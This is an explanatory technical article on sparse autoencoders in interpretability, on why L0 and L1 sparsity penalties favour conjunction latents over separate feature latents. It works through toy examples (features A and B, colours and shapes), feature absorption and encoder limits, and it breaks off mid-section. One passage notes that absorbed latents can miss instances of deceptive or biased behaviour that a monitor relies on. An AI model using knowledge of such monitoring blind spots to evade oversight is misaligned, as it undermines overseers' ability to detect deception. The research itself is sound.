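# Why sparsity objectives favour combined features over separate ones, and what description length changes

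## Sparse dictionaries and two ways to encode a pair of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs to read what the larger network represents at some point in its computation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms and how they relate to its behaviour. The technique is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, including Olshausen and Field's 1996 work, which neuroscientists know as a model of how brains process sensory signals.

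When two properties of a text often occur together, a sparse dictionary can describe the resulting activity in two ways. It can have one entry for each property and use both when both are present, or it can have an entry for the pair and use that alone. The choice between them depends on the quantity that training minimises, and the usual quantities reward using few entries.

### Activation vectors, features and latents

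A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic analysed a one-layer language model whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one per neuron. Examining the entries one at a time revealed little. For example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

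The leading explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents with its own direction, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". The activation vector on a token is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature. There may be many thousands of possible features, but only a few are present on any one token, and because of this sparsity it might be possible to recover the individual features from the sum.

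An SAE attempts that in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and c is a constant offset. A latent is one position in the list f together with its decoder direction. It is active, or fires, on a token when its number is above zero. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary's width, D, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors.

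Many papers also call the learned units "features". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves "latent" for the learned unit, because the method aims to establish that latents match the network's own features. The distinction matters here because a latent that fires only for a pair of features is a valid latent but matches neither feature.

### The loss, L0 and L1

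Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common form as a reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. Leaving out an auxiliary term that some designs add to revive latents that have stopped firing, it reads:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. In the second, S is some measure of how active the latents are, and a larger λ gives a sparser list but more reconstruction error.

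Two measures of S matter. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, which papers usually report as an average over many tokens. L1 is the sum of the activations on a token. If four latents have activations 0, 3, 0 and 0.5, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5.

Most people who want a sparse description have in mind something like a low L0, the number of active latents. L0 has no useful gradient for training, because a small change in an activation leaves the count unchanged. The early SAEs used L1 instead because it does have a useful gradient. The drawback is that L1 falls whenever an activation shrinks, even if the same latents stay active.

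Training could also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that a later alternative, which weights each activation by the length of its decoder direction, has the same solutions up to rescaling. The L1 penalties of two dictionaries are therefore comparable only with unit-length directions or with that weighting.

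Four designs account for most SAEs in the literature, and they differ in how they control sparsity. The ReLU SAE adds an L1 penalty to the loss. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold below which its activation becomes zero, and penalises L0 directly using a stand-in gradient. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more than k latents and others fewer.

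That last freedom makes a difference in practice. In Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's test on the language model GPT-2 Small, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80.

Only the ReLU design penalises the size of an activation. JumpReLU training applies a penalty for each active latent, while TopK and BatchTopK training allow a fixed number of active latents. When the number is fixed, a dictionary that uses one fewer latent for one part of a token can use another latent elsewhere in that token, which reduces the reconstruction error.

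### Two features, A and B

The simplest case has two features, A and B, each either absent or present at strength 1. Their directions, a and b, have length one and are orthogonal (at right angles), so neither feature interferes with reading the other. Each feature is present on 10% of tokens.

How often A and B appear on the same token also depends on their correlation ρ, which measures how far two on/off features co-occur beyond chance. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always appear together. If each feature appears on 10% of tokens, the share of tokens that contain both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

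A factored code is a dictionary with one latent per feature. For features A and B it has two latents, and a token with both features activates both. A conjunction latent fires only when two or more features are present together. A composite code is a dictionary with conjunction latents, in which the latents for the constituent features stay off whenever their conjunction fires. For A and B it has three latents: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both together.

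| Features on the token | Share at ρ = 0 | Share at ρ = 0.5 | Share at ρ = 1 | Active in the factored code | Active in the composite code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 85.5% | 90% | none | none |
| A only | 9% | 4.5% | 0% | A | A without B |
| B only | 9% | 4.5% | 0% | B | B without A |
| Both | 1% | 5.5% | 10% | A and B | A with B |

The composite code depends on the latents for A and B staying off when the conjunction latent fires. If they also fired, joint tokens would activate three latents, more than in the factored code. An ordinary ReLU encoder can keep them off. The reading of x along direction a, written a·x, is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and b·x is defined the same way for B. The latent for A without B computes ReLU(a·x − b·x), which is 1 on a token with A alone and 0 on a token with both, because the negative weight on b cancels the reading along a. The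 conjunction latent computes ReLU(a·x + b·x − 1), which is above zero only when both features are present, and its decoder direction points along a + b.

Both codes can therefore reconstruct every token exactly, so any preference between them in training must come from the sparsity term or from a limit on the number of latents. This assumes the features are on/off. If the strengths of A and B vary independently, their ratio changes from token to token, and a single direction along a + b no longer fits every joint token.

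### Three colours and three shapes

In the second example, every token has one of three colours (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (triangle, square, circle). All nine combinations are equally common, so colour and shape are independent.

A dictionary can store this world in a factored code, which has six attribute latents, one for each colour and each shape. It can also use a composite code, which has nine combination latents, such as "red triangle" and "red square". Two latents fire on every token in the factored code, and one fires in the composite code. The gap in width grows quickly with the number of values. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents in the factored code and 100 in the composite code.

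The composite dictionary has no separate latent for red. In the A and B example, the composite code still has a latent for A alone because A sometimes occurs alone. A colour never occurs without a shape, so the nine combinations cover every token and a latent for plain "red" would be unnecessary. A researcher searching that dictionary for the network's representation of red would find the red direction only as a component of three latents.

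Colour and shape are a common example in this literature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses them to define feature composition, the merging of distinct concepts into one latent, and stresses that this can happen even when the network treats the concepts as independent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same "red triangle" example. Both papers credit the point to Wattenberg and Viégas (2024).

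### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Two neighbouring effects appear in almost every discussion of composite latents.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a small one. For example, a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no latent for punctuation in general remains.

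Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It occurs when the dictionary still has a latent for a general property, but that latent fails to fire on some tokens with the property because a narrower latent covers them. In their example, a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes the "starts with S" direction.

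Absorption is a composite code for a pair in which one feature implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so the code needs no latent for "short, but without the S". It needs only two latents, one for "starts with S, but is not short" and one for "short", the same number as the factored code. A and B can each occur alone, so a composite code for them needs a third latent. Chanin and colleagues worry about the effect on monitoring. Someone who relies on a latent to flag biased or deceptive behaviour needs it to fire on every instance, but an absorbed latent misses some instances while seeming reliable on the rest.

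### How the question arose

Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries in October 2023. In the smallest, with 512 latents, one latent fired most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem" as the next token. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, they found more specific versions of this latent. One for machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

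They thought the finer latents were closer to something real. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. On this view, the network itself packs many similar, highly specific features into tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarises them coarsely.

In a February 2024 LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till suggested another reading, that the network may have one feature for the token "the" and another for mathematical prose, and that the SAE merges them. He argued that the sparsity penalty causes this merger. When two features occur together, one latent for the combination replaces two separate ones, so a dictionary with room for common combinations will learn them, possibly instead of rarer features. A wider dictionary has more room, which would explain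 why latents become more specific as width grows.

Bricken and colleagues interpret a wider dictionary as coming closer to the network's own features, while Till interprets it as adding more artifacts of the training objective. Both interpretations predict the next-token effects that Bricken and colleagues saw, because a latent whose direction is the sum of a "the" direction and a "machine learning" direction would also raise the probability of machine learning nouns. Dorrell describes the general difficulty as deciding whether a result reflects interesting behaviour in the network or a distortion that the SAE imposes.

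Till names the L1 penalty as the cause, but the saving he describes is in the number of active latents, which is L0. L1 penalises magnitude, and a single latent that represents two features may need a larger activation than a latent for either feature alone. Neither penalty counts the size of the dictionary, so nine latents are penalised no more than six as long as fewer of them fire. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to a receiver within a stated error, can also count the dictionary if the sender must transmit it. Which code does each objective favour, the factored or the composite, and how does the answer depend on how often the features occur together and how many latents the dictionary can hold?

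## The cost of one token under L0 and L1

Both codes for A and B reconstruct the input exactly, so their losses under an L0 penalty differ only in the term λ times the average number of active latents.

### Counting active latents

Write p_A for the share of tokens that contain A, p_B for the share that contain B, and p_AB for the share that contain both. In the factored code the latent for A fires on every token with A, and the latent for B on every token with B. The average number of active latents per token is therefore

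p_A + p_B

In the composite code no token activates more than one latent. The latent for A without B fires on a share p_A − p_AB of tokens, the latent for B without A on p_B − p_AB, and the conjunction latent on p_AB. Together:

(p_A − p_AB) + (p_B − p_AB) + p_AB = p_A + p_B − p_AB

The composite code uses one fewer latent on each token where both features occur, and the same number on every other token. On average, it therefore uses p_AB fewer latents per token, where p_AB is the frequency with which the two features occur together.

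When each feature is present on 10% of tokens and the two are independent, p_AB is 0.01. The separate code then averages 0.20 active latents per token, and the combined code averages 0.19. If the features occur together on 5% of tokens (a correlation of about 0.44), the separate code still averages 0.20, but the combined code averages 0.15.

Correlation therefore affects only the size of the saving. Independent features sometimes occur together by chance, and each time they do, one fewer latent fires. Even negatively correlated features give a small saving, as long as they sometimes occur together. For two features that are each active 10% of the time, the saving reaches zero at ρ = −0.11, where they never occur together, so the conjunction latent never fires and the two codes are the same.

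The reduction in active latents is much larger in the world of three colours and three shapes, although colour and shape are independent there too. Each of the nine combinations occurs on a ninth of the tokens, so giving one combination its own latent lowers the average number of active latents per token by a ninth. Doing this for all nine lowers it from two to one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare two active latents out of six in the factored code with one out of nine in the combined code. They use the difference to explain why some latents in their larger dictionaries resembled several latents of a smaller dictionary.

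TopK training has no sparsity term in its loss, but the same quantity appears in the reconstruction error. Suppose the limit is one active latent per token. On a token with both A and B, the factored code has to leave one feature out, giving a squared error of 1, while the composite code has no error. Averaged over all tokens, the factored code's extra error is p_AB.

### A different route to pair features

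Leask and colleagues credit the prediction that sparsity favours combinations to several earlier works. One of them, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), makes a different argument, which involves no sparsity penalty and concerns how a network could represent relations. If the network adds a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. One proposed remedy multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and compresses the resulting table back into a single vector. Such a network would have a separate direction for each ordered pair, so m features would give m² potential pair features, and a thousand would give a million.

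Wattenberg and Viégas point to a possible sign of this in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, which had one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

If the network multiplies its vectors, the pair direction is part of the network, and the SAE's pair latent captures it. If the L0 argument is right, the network has only the directions a and b, and the pair latent comes from the SAE's objective.

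For networks that only add their vectors, Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable dictionary-learning algorithm to recover the individual features. In their example, each of m features is present independently on a share 1/m of tokens. The L0 incentive to combine features is then spread thinly across many possible combinations. With m = 1,000, a given pair occurs together on one token in a million, so a latent for that pair lowers the average number of active latents per token by one millionth. A dictionary with a latent for every combination would average 0.63 active latents per token, against 1 for the factored code, but achieving the full reduction takes about half a million pair latents, plus latents for triples and larger groups.

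### The latents for A and B have to switch off

Till points out in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that there is no gain in sparsity if the latents for A, B and their conjunction all fire when both features are present. The average number of active latents per token is then p_A + p_B + p_AB. If each feature is present on 10% of tokens, this is 0.21 when the features are independent and 0.25 when they occur together on 5% of tokens. If only the latent for B switches off, a token with both features activates two latents, the same as in the factored code. L0 falls below that of the factored code only when the latents for A and B both stay off.

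Till notes that the encoder needs negative weights and suitable offsets for this, and a commenter on his post supplied the directions for two features. They match the three ReLU latents already given for A and B, which have these activations:

| Features on the token | a·x | b·x | ReLU(a·x − b·x) | ReLU(b·x − a·x) | ReLU(a·x + b·x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
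| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each token with at least one feature activates exactly one latent. Without the offset of −1 in the last column, the conjunction latent would have an activation of 1 on every token with A alone or B alone, because its direction overlaps with both.

This is hard to see from the decoder. The latent for A without B has decoder direction a, the same as the plain latent for A in a factored code. The two differ in the encoder, where the composite version has a negative weight along b. Someone who identifies latents by comparing decoder directions with a known direction for A would find a perfect match, and would have to look at tokens with both features to notice that the latent is inactive there.

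The table is for features that are either on or off. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.5, the latent for A without B and the conjunction latent both fire, which removes the L0 saving on that token.

### Measuring activations instead of counting them

L1 sums the activations, so it also depends on the length of the vector that the latents have to reconstruct. Let A have strength s and B strength t on some token, and let their directions a and b be unit vectors at an angle θ. Leaving out the constant offset, the activation vector is s·a + t·b. The factored code has activations s and t, so its L1 is s + t.

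A single latent whose unit-length direction points straight at the activation vector needs an activation equal to the vector's length:

√(s² + t² + 2st·cos θ)

The square of s + t is s² + t² + 2st. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the L1 penalty for the single latent is never larger than for two separate latents, and it is smaller whenever the two directions differ. This is the triangle inequality. For two features of strength 1, the reduction in the penalty depends only on the angle between their directions.

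| Angle between a and b | L1 with two latents | L1 with one latent along a + b | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90° | 2 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 60° | 2 | 1.73 | 13% |
| 30° | 2 | 1.93 | 3% |
| 0° | 2 | 2.00 | none |

The L1 penalty saved by combining two features shrinks to zero as their directions align. Under L0, keeping them separate still adds one active latent on every token where both occur.

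When two orthogonal features occur on the same token, the composite code's L1 is lower by 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Its average L1 is therefore p_A + p_B − 0.59·p_AB. If each feature occurs on 10% of tokens, the separate code's average L1 is 0.200. The composite code's is 0.194 if the features are independent and 0.171 if they occur together on 5% of tokens. In the colour and shape example, L1 on every token is 2 for the separate code and 1.41 for the composite code. L1 therefore favours the composite code too, by a little more than half the L0 margin.

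Dorrell argues more generally that if two latents explain a data point and the dictionary has spare latents, a third latent pointing directly at the data point can explain it equally well with less activity. With unlimited width, this leads to one latent for each direction in the data.

These figures assume exact reconstruction, but L1 training shrinks activations. Accounting for this changes the comparison only slightly. With the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·L1, the best activation for a single latent is λ/2 below the value that gives exact reconstruction. The loss on a joint token is then 2λ − λ²/2 for the factored code with orthogonal features and √2·λ − λ²/4 for the conjunction latent. At λ = 0.1, these losses are 0.195 and 0.139, a gap of 0.056, compared with 0.059 under exact reconstruction. The conjunction latent has the lower loss for every λ small enough to keep the factored latents active.

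### Why the length of the decoder directions matters

The L1 comparison makes sense only if all decoder directions have the same length. For example, the conjunction latent in the encoder table has an activation of 1 on a joint token, so its decoder direction must be a + b, which has length 1.41. Summing raw activations would give this latent an L1 of 1, the same as its L0, and the table of angles would be wrong. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by requiring decoder directions to have unit length. L0 doesn't need this rule because rescaling an activation doesn't change the number of active latents.

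If decoder directions must have unit length, the conjunction latent has direction (a + b)/√2 and activation √2, so its L1 cost is √2, the length of the vector a + b that it reconstructs.

Anthropic later moved to another solution. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with up to about 34 million latents on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They let the decoder directions take any length and put the length into the penalty:

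loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The two versions have the same minimum loss. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction d by a positive number σ and dividing its activations f by σ changes neither f·d nor f‖d‖, so the reconstruction and the weighted penalty stay the same. One can therefore take any dictionary trained with the weighted penalty and rescale each latent until its direction has length one, without changing the loss. At that length the weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty. The optima of the two versions differ only in how each latent divides its contribution between activation and direction.

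Dorrell derives the equivalence from a third objective, which penalises the squared length of each decoder direction plus the square of the latent's total activation. For each latent, the best σ makes these two terms equal. Substituting it leaves the product of length and total activation, which is the weighted penalty. Dorrell infers that the improvements Templeton and colleagues saw after the switch must come from easier optimisation, since the optimal dictionaries are the same. Switching between the two penalties therefore cannot change whether the factored or the composite code is penalised less.

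### Fewer latents or a shorter path

The two penalties can be pictured as measures of a walk from the origin to the activation vector, in which each active latent is a straight leg along its own direction. L0 is the number of legs, and L1 is the total distance. Walking along a and then along b takes two legs and a distance of 2. Walking straight there along the conjunction latent takes one leg and a distance of 1.41.

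A single latent that points exactly at the target has the lowest possible cost under both L0 and L1, which is why the two measures agree on A and B. They can disagree when no such latent exists. Suppose a dictionary can build a + b either from the latents for A and B, or from three other latents spaced evenly around the direction of a + b, each 15° away from it. The activations of the three latents sum to 1.46, while those of A and B sum to 2, so the three latents have a lower L1 cost. Their L0 cost is higher, because three latents are active instead of two.

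L0 and L1 also disagree about codes between factored and composite. Suppose the conjunction latent supplies a share q of the activation vector on tokens with both A and B, and the latents for A and B supply the rest. A ReLU encoder can do this for any q between 0 and 1. The latent for A computes ReLU(a·x − q·b·x), which is 1 on a token with A alone and 1 − q on a token with both. The latent for B does the same with a and b swapped, and the conjunction latent's activation is q times its value in the composite code. Reconstruction is exact at every q.

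On a joint token, the L1 of this mixture is 2 − 0.59q, so each small step towards the composite code lowers the penalty. The number of active latents (L0) is two at q = 0, three at every value in between, and one at q = 1. For independent features that are each active on 10% of tokens, the average L0 is 0.20 at q = 0, 0.21 in between, and 0.19 at q = 1.

Till's condition that the other two latents must stay off is therefore strict for L0 but looser for L1, where a conjunction latent lowers the penalty even if it replaces only part of their activation. His post attributes combined latents to the L1 penalty, and the geometry supports this. Once a spare latent is available, L1 training can move from the factored code to the composite code without the loss rising. Under an exact L0 penalty, the loss rises slightly partway along the same route. That rise may not impede training in practice, because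 JumpReLU SAEs learn from an approximation of the L0 gradient.

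## When the factored code costs no more

The savings computed so far assume that A and B always appear at strength 1 and that each group of features, such as the colours, has exactly one active member per token. If either assumption fails, much of the L0 saving can disappear, but the L1 saving is harder to remove.

### Features with different strengths

On a token with A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.5, the conjunction latent no longer lowers L0. It supplies 0.5a + 0.5b, and the latent for A has to add the remaining 0.5a, so two latents are active, the same number as in the factored code.

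L1 still falls. The conjunction latent has an activation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, and the latent for A has 0.5. Together they cost 1.21, against 1.5 for the factored code. For strengths s and t, the same steps give

√2·min(s, t) + |s − t|

which is lower than s + t by 0.59 times the weaker strength.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | L0, factored | L0, with conjunction latent | L1, factored | L1, with conjunction latent |
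|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

With exact reconstruction, the L0 saving remains only on tokens where the two strengths match, which almost never happens if they vary continuously and independently. The L1 saving is proportional to the strength of the weaker feature. If both strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the conjunction latent lowers the average L1 of a joint token by 20%, compared with 29% for on/off features.

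An SAE can also leave some reconstruction error. With only the conjunction latent active, the squared error is (s − t)²/2, which is 0.125 at strengths 1 and 0.5. If the L0 penalty λ per active latent is above 0.125, leaving this error gives a lower loss than activating a second latent, and the combined code regains part of its L0 advantage. If λ is below 0.125, the second latent fires and the two codes tie.

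### One latent for each ratio

A wider dictionary could avoid the second latent by including several conjunction latents, each for a different ratio of A to B. Till's original argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* assumed that the two features fire in roughly fixed proportions. He pointed out that without this assumption, an SAE may use spare latents for combinations of the same two features in other proportions.

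The number of latents needed depends on the error allowed. Directions between a and b span an arc of 90°. If n latents divide that arc evenly, no activation vector is more than 45°/n from the nearest latent, and the squared error is at most sin²(45°/n) of the vector's squared length. Keeping it below 1% takes 8 latents, and keeping it below 0.1% takes 25. If a and b are only ever on or off, their sum always has the same direction, so one latent is enough. For three features that occur together in any proportions, the latents have to cover a patch of a sphere, so halving the largest allowed angle takes roughly four times as many latents.

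An ordinary SAE encoder also has trouble activating only the nearest of these latents. Each latent computes ReLU(w·x + β), so it fires on one side of a straight line in the plane of a and b. If β is zero, the line passes through the origin, and the latent fires on the same range of ratios at every overall strength, but that range always reaches at least one axis. To fire only on a narrow range in the middle, the latent needs a negative β, which makes the range depend on the vector's length. For example, a latent that fires only within 5.6° of its direction on vectors of length 1 fires within 60° on vectors of length 2, and never fires on vectors of length 0.9.

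Till raised this difficulty in the comments on his post, after a reader suggested that an infinitely wide SAE could reach perfect sparsity. He doubted that a single hidden layer could keep neighbouring latents off unless all inputs had the same magnitude.

An experiment on a simpler shape supports his view. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. When the radius was fixed, the SAEs tiled the circle, with each latent covering a short arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of latents. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the circle, and the loss stopped falling at a smaller dictionary size. The encoder's sensitivity to length would explain this, at least in part. Michaud and colleagues leave open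 whether features in real networks vary in strength this way.

### What the encoder can compute

Even with a single conjunction latent, the encoder has a problem. To reconstruct the token exactly, the conjunction latent should supply as much of a + b as the weaker feature allows, which is min(s, t). The on/off encoder computes ReLU(s + t − 1) instead. The two agree whenever the stronger feature has strength 1, so the token with strengths 1 and 0.5 comes out right. Other tokens do not:

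- At strengths 0.5 and 0.5, none of the three latents fires, and the whole activation vector is lost.
- At strengths 2 and 2, the conjunction latent supplies 3 units of a + b where 2 are present.
- With A alone at strength 2, the conjunction latent fires although B is absent, and adds a + b to a correct reconstruction of A.

No other choice of weights fixes this. Suppose the latent computes ReLU(αs + βt + γ). It stays off for A alone at any strength only if α and γ are zero or negative, and for B alone only if β is too, in which case it never fires. If strengths have a maximum S, a conjunction latent can stay off whenever A or B appears alone, but it misses every joint token whose strengths add up to less than S. The factored encoder avoids this problem because ReLU(a·x) returns the strength of A exactly, whatever the strength of B.

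O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general limit of this kind in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their "amortisation gap" is the difference between the code an SAE's encoder returns and the best sparse code for the same input, which an algorithm could find by solving an optimisation problem for each token. They consider inputs with at most K active sources, where K is at least 2, compressed into a space with fewer dimensions than sources. An encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity cannot recover the sparse code for every input, even when the space has enough dimensions to make recovery possible in principle. They illustrate the theorem with three sources in two dimensions, the same arrangement as the three latents of the composite code in the plane of a and b.

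*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only when the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. Dorrell finds that the standard encoder loses nothing when the dictionary directions are orthogonal. The factored code for A and B meets that condition, but the composite code does not, because the conjunction direction is 45° from both a and b. In Dorrell's formula for the optimal code, each latent must also subtract an amount that depends on how active the overlapping latents are. A one-step encoder can't do this because it has no connections between latents.

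So when features vary in strength, an ideal coder would get the composite code's full L1 advantage, but in a trained SAE, reconstruction error offsets part of it.

### Several active features in each group

The other simplification was that each group has one active feature per token. The post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that an SAE will learn the composite code in a world of two colours and two shapes, where both codes need four latents. When a commenter objected that SAEs do not find only composed features, the reply agreed and gave a counterexample.

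If two groups each have 9 features, with an average of 3 active at a time, a factored dictionary has 18 latents and activates 6 per token. A dictionary of all pairs has 81 latents and activates 9, one for each pairing of an active feature in the first group with one in the second. With these numbers, a well-tuned SAE would learn the factored dictionary.

With m₁ features active in one group and m₂ in the other, the comparison is between m₁ + m₂ and m₁ × m₂. The factored code has the lower L0 when

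(m₁ − 1)(m₂ − 1) > 1

When each group has two active features, both codes use 4 latents. If one group always has a single active feature, the pair dictionary uses one fewer latent than the factored code, however many features are active in the other group.

The count of 9 assumes that every possible pair fires, which reconstruction doesn't require. Call the active features u₁, u₂, u₃ and v₁, v₂, v₃, all orthogonal and at strength 1. The activation vector is their sum, and it is also the sum of three matched pairs:

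(u₁ + v₁) + (u₂ + v₂) + (u₃ + v₃)

Three pair latents therefore reconstruct the token exactly, with half the L0 of the factored code. Any of the six ways of matching the u's to the v's works. This arithmetic is not a training result, but it shows that the pair dictionary's L0 depends on how the encoder uses it.

| Active features per group | L0, factored | L0, all pairs fire | L0, matched pairs | L1, factored | L1, pair dictionary |
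|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

An encoder has no obvious way to find the matching in one step. The natural design computes ReLU(uᵢ·x + vⱼ·x − 1) for each pair, and this is 1 for all nine pairs of active features. Breaking the tie by order, with the first active u paired with the first active v and so on, would require a latent to test whether two ranks are equal, but a ReLU latent can only test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Matching pursuit, one of the algorithms that O'Neill and colleagues mention for replacing the encoder, picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats. On this token it finishes after three steps. The counterexample therefore holds for an L0 objective with the usual encoder, but not for an ideal coder.

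It also fails under L1, with either kind of encoder. Each of the three u's has to receive a total weight of 1 from the pair latents, so the weights on all pairs add up to 3. Each unit of weight adds √2, the length of u + v, to the L1, so the total is 4.24 whether three latents fire at full strength or nine fire at a third of it. The factored code has an L1 of 6. An L1 penalty therefore favours the 81 pair latents, but it doesn't push the SAE towards using three of them rather than nine.

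The counts in the counterexample are averages, and individual tokens can differ from them. Every pair latent adds equal amounts from both groups, so these latents can't exactly reconstruct a token with two active features in one group and four in the other. The factored code reconstructs any mixture of counts exactly. If the counts vary a lot, the pair dictionary loses some of its L1 saving to reconstruction error or extra latents.

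### When the data fit more than one set of features

So far we have assumed the features were known in advance and asked whether the dictionary would match them. But the activation vectors don't always determine which features produced them. If A and B always occur together at equal strength, every token that contains them contributes the same vector a + b, and we can't tell from the data how to divide it.

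The colours and shapes have a similar ambiguity. Adding any vector w to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves the nine sums unchanged. The SAE's constant offset adds more freedom. If the offset equals the vector for "red triangle", a factored dictionary needs only four latents, which change the colour to green or blue and the shape to square or circle. It averages 1.33 active latents per token, against 0.89 for a composite dictionary with eight latents, so the composite code's L0 advantage falls from 1 to 0.44 on the same data. If the offset is the average of the nine vectors, the L0 advantage is 1 again, and L1 is 1.63 for the factored code and 1.15 for the composite, so the saving remains 29%. The three colour directions then sum to zero and sit 120° apart. Dorrell shows in general that the directions for a category with no "off" state are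 linearly dependent, so they can never be orthogonal.

The case is subtler when strengths are continuous. Suppose one group contains two features with opposite directions, a and −a, and the other contains b and −b. Every token has one feature from each group, with strengths drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation vectors then fill a square evenly, and the four features point at the middles of its sides. Another dictionary could have four latents that point at the corners, each a conjunction such as a with b.

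Both dictionaries have four latents and activate two of them on almost every token, so L0 favours neither. L1 favours the diagonals by about 6%, even though they are not the directions that generated the data. For strengths s and t, the L1 penalty is s + t for the feature directions, which averages 1, and √2 times the larger strength for the diagonals, which averages 0.94.

This is not clearly a failure of the SAE, because both sets of directions describe the square exactly. Unlike the strengths along the diagonals, those along the original axes are independent, but neither L0 nor L1 measures independence. If the vectors filled a disc evenly instead of a square, every pair of perpendicular axes would do equally well on all of these criteria.

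In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader suggested that a researcher could in principle notice, without examining later layers, that a space splits into colour and shape. The reply was that the split may exist in the activations without the network using it, and that a network could just as well compute with 81 pair features because they suit its later layers. Another commenter thought this mattered less than it seemed, because latents for "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in that toy example, so their combined effect on later layers should match the effect of "red". On that view, a composite dictionary is harder to read but doesn't misrepresent the network.

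## Which combinations win a place in a dictionary of limited size

The composite code for A and B needs three latents and the factored code needs two, but so far we have not counted the extra latent against the composite code. In practice, researchers fix the dictionary size before training, so a latent for a pair takes the place of a latent for something else.

### Three latents for three features

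In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till considers a dictionary with three latents and a network with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The factored dictionary has one latent per feature. The composite dictionary uses all three latents for features 1 and 2, leaving none for feature 3.

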